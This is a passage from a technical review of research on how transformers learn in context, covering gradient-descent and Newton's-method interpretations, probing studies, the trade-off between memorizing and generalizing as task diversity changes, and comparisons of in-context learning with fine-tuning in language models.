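The poor fit with one layer may come from the prompt format, which put inputs and answers at separate positions. A model then needs a layer to pair them before it can take a gradient step, as in von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer experiment. The middle row is also ambiguous, because a model with too few layers to reach least squares could make predictions similar to ridge regression's without computing ridge regression.

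Width also mattered, and models came close to ridge regression with activation vectors of length 16 for inputs with 8 coordinates and length 32 for inputs with 16. The ridge construction stores a $d \times d$ matrix, which would take at least 64 and 256 entries respectively, so the trained models must use their activations more efficiently.

### What the probes found

Matching least squares doesn't show which algorithm a model runs, since gradient descent, Newton's method and the one-example-at-a-time inverse all end at the same coefficients. Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked for intermediate results inside the network. They froze a trained model and trained a probe, a small separate network, to read a given quantity from one layer's activations. On problems with 4 coordinates, they probed for $X^\top y$, which they call the moment vector, and for the least-squares coefficients $w$.

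Probes recovered the moment vector $X^\top y$ and the coefficients accurately from deep layers but not from the input layer. The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, as you'd expect if the model computes $X^\top y$ and then corrects it for overlap between the inputs. A probe with a nonlinear layer did better than a linear one, so the model, unlike the construction, doesn't store the coefficients as a plain list of numbers.

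A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. Because the prompt determines both quantities, a powerful enough probe could calculate them itself from the raw examples. That is less likely here because the probes failed on the input layer and recovered moments much less well from a control model. The control was trained with the same hidden coefficients in every prompt, so it could make predictions without learning from the examples.

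Even so, the probes can't show which algorithm the model runs, because ridge regression also uses $X^\top y$, and every method in the comparison produces some version of $w$. To show that the model relies on a stored $w$, researchers would have to change that $w$ inside the network and check that the predictions change accordingly.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper linear models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The models behaved like gradient descent early in training, but by the end they matched GD++, the variant that also changes the inputs at each layer, much better than plain gradient descent. For a model that applied one layer twice, GD++ with a single extra parameter reproduced the trained model almost perfectly, and interpolating between the two sets of weights worked again.

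To match a transformer with five separate layers, GD++ needed a learning rate and an input correction for each layer, or ten parameters. The two models' predictions again agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues think better weight alignment might fix this. For now, the five-layer evidence covers the model's predictions but not how its weights produce them.

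The theory is also weaker for deep models. Ahn and colleagues prove that GD++ with a preconditioner is essentially a critical point of the training loss, where the loss has no slope. Training could stop there, but it might not be the best solution, and they prove that other critical points exist. In their experiments, though, three-layer models trained on inputs with 5 coordinates converged to the predicted matrices, and their loss fell almost to zero. The learned steps also got longer from layer to layer, which makes sense because the inputs become better conditioned.

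Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that full transformers don't run gradient descent at all. They propose that the models do something like Newton's method, which here means improving an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

Each iteration squares the remaining relative error, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by a constant factor. For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 from the first section, $S = 5$, $X^\top y = 10$ and the hidden coefficient is 2. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$ gives:

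| Newton iterations | $M$ | Coefficient | Gradient steps with $\eta = 0.1$ that give the same coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 8 |

The last column is exact for any problem if $M_0$ is $\eta$ times the identity matrix, because $k$ Newton iterations then give the same coefficients as $2^k$ gradient steps. So comparing one layer's output with the two methods can't show which one the model is using. The methods differ in how quickly the model would progress from layer to layer.

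To measure this, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of up to 40 examples, where each input had 20 coordinates. They then trained a separate output layer at each depth to read out a prediction. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps whose errors were most similar to the transformer's. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. A 24-layer model also improved faster than gradient descent.

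Adjusting the learning rate doesn't let plain gradient descent match Newton's method, because each step still raises the highest available power of $S$ by only one, while each Newton iteration roughly doubles it.

A fixed preconditioner could still help gradient descent if all prompts had similar inputs, so Fu and colleagues also trained on inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the rest, with new random directions for every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these prompts. The transformer still solved them with 12 layers, matching about 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on the easy inputs. In general, the number of steps is proportional to the condition number for gradient descent, but only to its logarithm for Newton's method.

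This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method specifically. BFGS, which approximates the same second-order information differently, also kept pace with the transformer, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates "some second-order method". They prove that a transformer can run Newton's method at one iteration per layer, plus eight extra layers for setup and readout. The trained model's middle layers progressed at about three iterations per layer, so it can't have been using that construction. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) extends the comparison to classification by comparing trained transformers of 1 to 40 layers with Newton steps for logistic regression.

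The disagreement narrowed when Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that GD++ is a second-order method. With condition number $\kappa$ and a target error of $\epsilon$, it needs on the order of $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ layers, the same rate as Newton's method, because changes to the inputs compound from layer to layer. Two layers of GD++ reach the third power of $X^\top X$, as the previous section explained. By the same count, three layers reach the twelfth power, which would take 13 plain gradient steps. Fu and colleagues cite this result as support for their claim.

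The linear models of von Oswald and colleagues and the full transformers of Fu and colleagues may therefore run much the same algorithm, although nobody has shown that their internal calculations match. "Gradient descent" is a reasonable name for what the deep models do if it includes methods that transform the inputs as they run, but not if it means only repeated steps on a fixed loss surface.

### Prompts that break the assumptions

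The proofs for linear rules all assume that the hidden coefficients average zero over the training tasks. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and draws the coefficients around a nonzero mean $w_{\text{mean}}$. A sensible learner would take its gradient step from $w_{\text{mean}}$. The trained linear attention layers did worse than such a learner, and the gap grew in proportion to the squared length of $w_{\text{mean}}$.

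"Initialisation" in their title refers to the starting guess for the test input's answer, not the network's weights before training. This guess sits in the answer slot at the test position and is normally zero. The layer can compute the gradient step's correction to the default prediction $w_{\text{mean}} \cdot x_\star$, but it can't add the default itself, because everything it adds is a sum over the examples. When Xie and colleagues put $w_{\text{mean}} \cdot x_\star$ in the slot, using a vector learned in training, a single head matched the gradient step again.

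Extra heads reduced the gap but didn't close it. With 10 coordinates, the loss fell as heads were added, up to 11, and then levelled off. Xie and colleagues prove that more than 11 heads can't help. The heads can approximate the missing term with a sum over the examples, but this approximation varies randomly from prompt to prompt. It should become more accurate in longer prompts, but these experiments used only 10 examples per prompt.

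Xie and colleagues also state a theorem that, for infinitely long prompts, no setting of the weights is a stationary point unless the mean is zero. This is hard to reconcile with their own set-up, which has standard normal inputs and no noise. With an infinitely long prompt, the plain weighted sum of answers equals the hidden rule's prediction exactly, whatever the mean, so the error is at its minimum of zero. The experiments are better evidence, but they show only that, for short prompts, the exact match depends on a starting guess that one layer of linear attention can't produce. The small network in each block of a full transformer could supply that guess.

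Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, relaxed another assumption, that the examples in a prompt are independent. In text and most other sequences, neighbouring items tend to be related. Letey and colleagues let each input correlate with the ones near it and worked out what happens to linear attention when prompts are long and inputs have many coordinates. If the test input is independent of the examples, $\ell$ correlated examples are worth only

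$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the noise variance and $k_2$ measures the correlation between examples, with $k_2 = 1$ for none. For instance, if $k_2 = 4$ and there is no noise, 40 examples are worth 10. With $\rho = 1$ they are worth 16, since averaging repeated inputs still helps to cancel noise. The formula holds for weak correlations, and simulations depart from it when correlations extend over much of the prompt.

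Correlation between the test input and the examples has the opposite effect, because it gives the model extra information. In Letey and colleagues' experiments, this correlation helped linear attention modestly and softmax attention much more. They suggest that softmax attention can concentrate on the examples most informative about the test input, whereas linear attention uses only sums over all the examples.

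Softmax layers learn to approximate a gradient step when the examples are independent, as He and colleagues found. The standard experiments used prompts in which no example was especially related to the test input, so they may have understated the value of weighting examples by similarity. This remains a conjecture, because Letey and colleagues measured errors and didn't identify algorithms.

### Are these models mesa-optimizers?

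Von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained transformers become mesa-optimizers, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for learned models that themselves optimise something. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the claim to models trained to predict the next item in a sequence, with the hypothesis that training installs a gradient-based learning algorithm in the forward pass. For small models on regression prompts, the evidence supports a limited version of this. Deep models reduce the error on the examples layer by layer until they reach something close to least squares, without being programmed to do so. The case is weaker for one layer, which computes a single weighted sum. Training fixes its step length to reduce the error on test inputs, and this generally leaves the error on the examples well above its minimum. In both cases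 the model optimises a temporary linear rule for one prompt. The term "mesa-optimizer" is best known from discussions of AI systems that might pursue goals different from the ones they were trained on, but these experiments contain no evidence of goals in that sense, or of any aim that lasts beyond the prompt.

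## Does the model look up a task it has seen or solve a new one?

Small transformers can do either, depending on their training. A model trained on only a few tasks looks up the closest one, while one trained on many can solve new tasks from the prompt. Long training can also turn a model that solves new tasks back into one that looks up old ones.

A model can look up a task that it stored in its weights during training, using the examples in the prompt only to identify the task. This differs from retrieval in the earlier sections, which meant combining the answers of those examples. Retrieval from the prompt could be the same arithmetic as a gradient step, but retrieving a stored task and fitting a rule to the prompt give different answers, so experiments can tell them apart. Brown and colleagues left open the question of which one the model does in their footnote on GPT-3.

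### Two solutions with different answers

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with an exact formula for each behaviour. Before training, they drew a fixed pool of $M$ hidden linear rules, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, where $M$ is the task diversity. Every training prompt had new inputs and noise, but its rule came from the pool.

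The best possible predictor for these prompts is the memorizing solution:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m\, (w^{(m)} \cdot x_\star), \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^{(m)} \cdot x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^{(l)} \cdot x_i)^2\big)}$$

It measures how badly each stored rule fits the examples, turns these scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the stored rules' predictions. If the rule can instead be any draw from a standard normal distribution, the best predictor is the generalizing solution, which is ridge regression on the prompt with the noise variance as the penalty:

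$$\hat{y} = x_\star^\top (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Suppose the pool contains only the rules $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the noise variance is 0.1. The prompt is again $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, which the rule $(2,1)$ fits exactly. The rule $(2,0)$ predicts 2 for both examples, so its squared errors add up to 1. The rule $(0,1)$ predicts 0 and 1, so its squared errors add up to 8. The weights are proportional to $e^{-5}$ and $e^{-40}$, so almost all the weight goes to $(2,0)$.

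| | Prediction at (2,1) | Prediction at (0,1) | Prediction at (2,1) if both answers double |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Memorizing solution | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Generalizing solution | 4.81 | 0.99 | 9.62 |

At $(2,1)$ the stored rules predict 4 and 1, so the memorizing solution can't predict more than 4, however many examples the prompt contains. The generalizing solution gets closer to 5 with more examples. In the last column, ridge regression's prediction doubles when the answers double, because ridge regression is a linear smoother. The memorizing solution isn't a linear smoother, because its weights depend on the answers.

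Memorizing works better when the prompt is short and its rule is in the pool. If the pool contained $(2,1)$ instead of $(2,0)$, the single example $(1,0) \to 2$ would be enough to identify that rule, and the memorizing solution would predict 5.0. Ridge regression would predict 3.64, because the example contains no information about the second coefficient.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out how much context each solution needs in a simple model of text. Each document consists of words drawn at random from one of $D$ topics, where a topic is a set of word probabilities. Identifying a stored topic takes a number of words proportional to $\log D$, so going from 32 topics to 8,192 multiplies the required context by only 2.6. Estimating a new topic takes at least about as many words as there are in the vocabulary. They also object to calling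 the use of stored topics "memorizing", because the model stores the topics rather than the training documents and still has to handle new documents on those topics.

### More tasks in training

The training loss is computed only on tasks in the pool, and no predictor has a lower loss on those tasks than the memorizing solution, so it is surprising that training ever produces a different one.

Raventós and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on prompts with up to 16 examples, each with an 8-coordinate input. With up to about 64 rules in the pool, the models performed like the memorizing solution and, like it, did poorly on new rules. With more rules, they did better than the memorizing solution on new rules and worse on the ones in the pool. With tens of thousands of rules, their predictions were close to those of ridge regression.

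The clearest evidence of a change in behaviour came from training on more prompts without enlarging the pool of rules. The extra training pushed models towards the memorizing solution, as one would expect, for pools of up to about 16,000 rules, but it brought them closer to ridge regression for pools of 33,000 or more. Raventós and colleagues call the pool size at which the effect changes the task diversity threshold. It only doubled each time they doubled the number of coordinates, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

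They also checked whether the models were just using an approximate copy of the pool. They smoothed the memorizing solution by replacing each stored rule with a small cloud of similar rules, and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformers still did better. In another test, they used rules halfway between two stored ones. A model trained on 32 rules matched the memorizing solution on these, and a model trained on about 33,000 matched ridge regression.

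Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern with Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a pool of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten states each, and described the models' behaviour with four algorithms:

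| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses how often each state follows another |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves chains from training | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
| Estimates probabilities from the prompt | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |

In one study, researchers trained models on pools containing different numbers of Markov chains. To find out which statistics a model used, they shuffled the prompt, which destroys information about transitions but preserves the frequencies of the states. To detect retrieval, they gave the model a chain it had never seen and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random ones. Small pools led to retrieval and large pools to inference. With intermediate pools, models moved from retrieval to inference during training, then slowly back.

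A weighted mixture of the four algorithms reproduced the models' predictions almost perfectly. When Park, Lubana and colleagues chose the weights using only training chains, the mixture also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. The balance among the algorithms depended on prompt length as well as on diversity and training time. Making the model four times wider multiplied the number of chains needed for bigram inference by 16, probably because a wider model can store chains more easily.

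*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a related pattern from theory, in which test loss rises as training continues if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many. Greater task diversity helps most when the context is long.

### Does the ability to solve new tasks last?

Researchers use the term "transience" for cases in which a model learns to solve new tasks and then loses the ability with further training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat a model's prediction as a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing solutions, and give the log-odds in favour of memorizing after $t$ training steps as

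$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta C$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is on the training tasks than the generalizing solution's, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex the memorizing solution is. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler, generalizing solution. The loss term grows with training and eventually favours memorizing. A larger pool of training tasks takes more information to store, which raises $\Delta C$, and makes the two solutions more similar, which lowers $\Delta L$. The time until memorizing takes over therefore grows faster than the pool does.

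Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers for each type of task, including $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. With these, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions for linear regression, and it also worked well for classification and for drawing coloured balls from urns. This is strong evidence that the mixture describes the models' behaviour. The explanation in terms of complexity is less certain, because they measured complexity by compressing each solution's code and data with ordinary compression software. They acknowledge that this may be a poor measure of how hard a solution is to build in a transformer.

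Their results also conflict with the idea of a permanent threshold. In the urn task, even models trained on very diverse pools drifted slowly towards memorizing. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift above their threshold when they trained small models for four times as long, but no finite experiment can rule out a later drift.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They studied two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains and found two thresholds:

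- At about 94 chains, generalizing starts to develop before memorizing can take over. This threshold depends on the speed of learning. Slowing down the generalizing part of the network roughly doubled it, and giving the model the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold.
- At about 7,000 chains, the network runs out of capacity to store them. Below this number, generalizing is eventually lost with enough training. Above it, generalizing should last.

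They got the larger figure by extrapolating from how long smaller pools took to memorize, and a separate estimate gave about 5,000. Capacity also helps explain why Raventós and colleagues found a higher threshold when they enlarged their small models. Cagnetta and Christensen likewise conclude that memorizing always wins as the training data grow, unless something limits the model's parameters or its training. In their model of text, it emerges once the number of words in the training data exceeds the number of topics times the vocabulary size, which is about 16,000 for 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary.

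Gibson and colleagues also found separate mechanisms in the network. When the model is memorizing, it combines information from the whole prompt into a vector that identifies the chain, and a later layer turns this vector into predictions. When they took the vector from a prompt generated by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a prompt from another, the predictions matched the first chain. This is direct evidence that the model uses the vector to retrieve a stored task.

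When the model generalizes, it finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and averages what came after them. This is retrieval in the earlier sense, since the prediction comes from matching items in the prompt. The model can therefore solve a new task by retrieving from the prompt, so evidence that it isn't recalling a stored task is not evidence that it is doing gradient descent.

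A single model can also use both approaches. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) found that small transformers represent familiar tasks as weighted averages of stored vectors, one for each training task. The weights follow the probability of each task given the prompt, much like $p_m$ in the memorizing solution. For new tasks, the models use directions nearly at right angles to those vectors, and these directions appear only when the training tasks are diverse enough.

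### Kernel regression over whole prompts

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Joseph Turnbull and Jamie Simon show that ordinary kernel regression first learns the generalizing solution and later the memorizing one. Transience therefore doesn't require a transformer, or even a network that learns its own internal representations.

Turnbull and Simon write each prompt, with its examples and test input, as one long vector, and use kernel ridge regression to learn the mapping from these vectors to the correct answers. Their kernel compares whole training prompts, unlike the kernels in the earlier sections, which compare the examples within one prompt. Their result is about how a learner acquires in-context learning, and it doesn't support the view that a transformer's forward pass is kernel smoothing over the examples.

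The kernels they consider learn simple functions first. With few training prompts, kernel regression recovers only the low-degree polynomial parts of its target, and more prompts add the higher-degree parts. The target here is the memorizing solution, because all the training prompts come from the pool. The first part it learns is the average stored rule, $\bar{w}$, applied to the test input. With $N$ examples per prompt and $d$ coordinates of variance $1/d$, the prediction after the next important part is approximately

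$$\hat{y} \approx \bar{w} \cdot x_\star + \frac{d}{N+d+1}\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i - \frac{N}{d}\,\bar{w}\Big) \cdot x_\star$$

The new terms have degree three, because each multiplies an answer, an example input and the test input. If $\bar{w}$ is zero, the formula is one gradient step starting from zero, with the same step length that an optimal linear attention layer learns from noiseless prompts of this kind. Learning this part takes about $N^2d^2/2$ training prompts, or roughly 8,200 for 16 examples with 8 coordinates.

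The remaining parts pull predictions towards the stored rules. A pool with only two rules, $+1$ and $-1$, shows how this works when inputs have a single coordinate. With $m = \sum_i x_i y_i$, the coefficient that the memorizing solution applies simplifies to

$$\tanh\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\Big) = \frac{m}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\Big)^3 + \dots$$

where the series holds for small $m/\sigma^2$. The full function is nearly always close to $+1$ or $-1$. Its linear part is proportional to $m$, so it can also produce the values in between. Kernel regression learns the best-fitting polynomial instead of copying the coefficients of this series. For ten standard normal inputs and a noise variance of 0.1, the best linear fit is about $m/12.1$. If the true rule is 0.5, $m$ is typically about 5, so the linear fit gives 0.41 while the memorizing solution gives 1. In this sense,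 generalizing is a truncated form of memorizing. The truncation also explains why the result is 0.41 and not 0.5, since a single gradient step falls short of ridge regression when the prompt has few examples.

Turnbull and Simon show that the higher-degree parts depend on statistics of the pool beyond its mean and covariance, such as its skewness (how lopsided it is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). These statistics vanish for a normal distribution. A larger random sample of rules looks more like the normal distribution it came from, and they argue that this is largely why task diversity helps.

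To test this, they chose pools of rules with particular statistics. One pool had only four rules in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. They trained a random-feature network (a wide two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights) on this pool. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorized the four rules after a billion training prompts.

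They then trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 rules each, with the pools differing mainly in kurtosis. All the models first approached the generalizing solution. Those trained on a pool with ordinary kurtosis began to memorize earliest, those with reduced kurtosis began later, and those with none kept generalizing until the end of training. Since every pool had the same number of rules, this is good evidence that the number of tasks isn't the only thing that affects whether and when a model memorizes.

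The evidence for the full sequence in kernel regression is weaker. The experiments with exact kernels stopped at about 50,000 prompts, before memorizing begins, and the rest of the curve is a theoretical prediction that extends to $10^{12}$ prompts. Random-feature networks showed the later rise in error on new tasks, after about ten million prompts. For many of the experiments, Turnbull and Simon designed a kernel that left out terms irrelevant to the task, because ordinary kernels would have needed too much data. The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

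Still, the result shows that transience alone is not evidence of competing mechanisms inside a model, because it also occurs in learners with fixed features. Gibson and colleagues did, however, find such mechanisms in transformers, and moved the threshold by interfering with them. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, whose features are fixed, with one that learns features. A more diverse pool of training tasks improves both on new tasks, but the kernel learner loses accuracy on the training tasks, whereas for the feature learner the main effect is the improvement on new tasks.

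### Recognising a task in text

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training data, so researchers can't calculate the memorizing solution. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a less direct test. It distinguishes task recognition, in which the examples show the model which familiar task to perform, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels.

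They measured these abilities by changing the labels in prompts from 16 classification datasets. In one version, they assigned the usual labels at random, so the prompt still showed the kind of task, but the pairing of inputs and labels contained no useful information. In another, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, matched to the classes differently in each prompt, so a model could succeed only by learning the mapping from the examples.

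With random labels, accuracy stayed above chance but barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 percentage points above chance with 8 examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large models improved steadily. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-weight model from the OPT family did as well with abstract labels as with normal ones. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

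A model that succeeds with abstract labels may be solving a task that is only partly new. In the restaurant prompt from the first section, the link between complaints and "green" is new, but telling complaints from praise is a familiar task. A model could recognise that task and learn only which colour stands for which opinion. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the new labels to concepts it already has. They also leave open whether task learning involves implicit gradient descent, because their tests measure only accuracy.

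## Do language models trained on text do either of these things?

Nobody has shown that a language model trained on text learns from its prompt by gradient descent. The evidence for kernel smoothing is somewhat better, but it comes mostly from a few attention heads in one older model. Studies from 2026 found that language models predict unfamiliar functions well and hold much of the information needed for a task in a small part of their activations, but neither finding identifies the algorithm the models use.

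### The case for implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt. They started from the dual form, in which a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its starting weights plus linear attention over its training data, and applied it in reverse. Let $X'$ hold the vectors for the text of the examples, and $X$ those for the text of the test input. Without the softmax and the scaling factor, the output of an attention head is

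$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\, q$$

The head would compute the first product even with no examples, so Dai and colleagues treat $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ as the initial weights. ZSL stands for zero-shot learning, meaning answering without examples. They treat $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ as a weight update and call the examples' value vectors "meta-gradients".

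This algebra holds for any attention layer without a softmax, including one with random weights. A gradient contains an error signal, which comes from comparing a prediction with an answer. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues computes that error signal in its value matrix, but the algebra does not require a language model's value vectors to contain any error signal.

Removing the softmax matters too. If a share $\alpha$ of the head's attention goes to the examples, its exact output is

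$$(1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{test}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{examples}}$$

where each $a$ is the head's average of the values over one part of the prompt. The examples therefore shrink the original output as well as adding to it. Because $\alpha$ changes with the query vector, no fixed change to the weights has the same effect. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than their approximation.

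They also compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning in two language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, on the same examples, in the same order and format, for a single pass. They then listed four things the two processes share: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, take them in the same order and act on attention. The first is the claim they were testing, and the others mostly follow from the fine-tuning setup.

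Their measurements are more informative:

| Measure | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the test input | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
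| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

The two similarity scores are cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The percentages in the first row would be high even if the two processes had little in common. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples and 92.7% with them, so the examples corrected at least about three-quarters of its original errors.

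The random baselines are also easy to beat. Fine-tuning and in-context learning both make the model better at the same task, so the changes they cause should resemble each other more than they resemble noise, whatever the mechanism.

The accuracies suggest that fine-tuning and in-context learning differ. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised the smaller model's SST-2 accuracy only from 70.5% to 73.9%. On AGNews, a task of classifying news stories by topic, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.3% with fine-tuning and to 79.2% with in-context learning.

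Dai and colleagues also added momentum to attention, by analogy with gradient descent with momentum. They added a weighted sum of earlier value vectors to each attention output, with smaller weights for more distant vectors. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. But momentum also makes a model favour recent text, which they note was already known to help language models, so the improvement isn't specific evidence for gradient descent.

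### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the smaller model and found problems with the scores and the baselines. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length one before measuring how it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the output without examples is $z$, and that in-context learning and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, both at right angles to $z$ and $\sqrt{3}$ times as long. After rescaling, the two changes point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$. Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, Deutch and colleagues' own average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

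They also scored models with random weights. An untrained model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. For attention patterns, they compared how each process changed the patterns relative to the model without examples. The original score compared the patterns themselves, so it could be high because neither process had changed them much.

| Dataset | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention pattern, trained | Attention pattern, untrained |
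|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the trained model scored higher only on CB. This is strong evidence that the similarity Dai and colleagues found in attention outputs isn't a sign of learning. The results for attention patterns are less clear, because the trained model scored much higher on SST-5 and somewhat higher on two other datasets.

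The structure of a transformer is another reason to expect in-context learning to match fine-tuning poorly. A transformer runs its layers in order, so the effect of the examples on one layer can depend only on that layer and the ones before it. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction "layer causality". Fine-tuning passes the prediction error back from the last layer to the first, so the change to an early layer depends on all the later ones.

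Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next word using the model's final output matrix, then changes its weights to reduce its own error without passing anything to the other layers. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention patterns, but the fit is still poor. They also found that the new method has larger gradients, so part of the improvement might come from changing the layers more strongly.

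All these scores test whether every layer changes as if gradient descent had updated the model's own weights. Deutch and colleagues point out that a looser correspondence could still hold, for example if only some layers perform gradient descent.

### Tests on LLaMA-7B

The constructions prove that, for certain tasks, a transformer with suitable weights can learn in context by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished this from the claim that models learn this way after ordinary training on text. They tested the second claim mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights.

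They first compared LLaMA's weights with those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. For vectors of LLaMA's size, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, whereas far fewer of LLaMA's weights are close to zero. This difference is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it seems, because rotating the vectors that a layer works with, and changing its matrices to match, fills in the zeros without changing any prediction. A trained model could therefore run the same algorithm with hardly any zeros in its matrices.

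Another objection is that the layer would need the number of examples, $N$, to compute the factor $\eta/N$ in the construction, and this factor is infinite for a prompt with no examples. Tests by He and colleagues on longer prompts showed that this is a problem for linear attention but much less of one for softmax attention.

Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, through part of its training. Its in-context performance on AGNews barely changed while its weights kept changing. In-context learning therefore can't depend on one exact setting of the weights, although many settings could carry out the same algorithm.

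In their most direct test, they gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for 200 passes of fine-tuning. They then compared the model's ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). The lists from in-context learning and fine-tuning overlapped much less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Nobody knows which of LLaMA's weights might contain an implicit model, so they also tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle layer or one late layer, but the gap remained.

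But fine-tuned models also differed from each other by this measure. When Shen and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes, most pairs of fine-tuned models overlapped little, except those at an early stage of training. Because the measure often fails to match one run of gradient descent with another, it can't rule out that in-context learning is some form of gradient descent.

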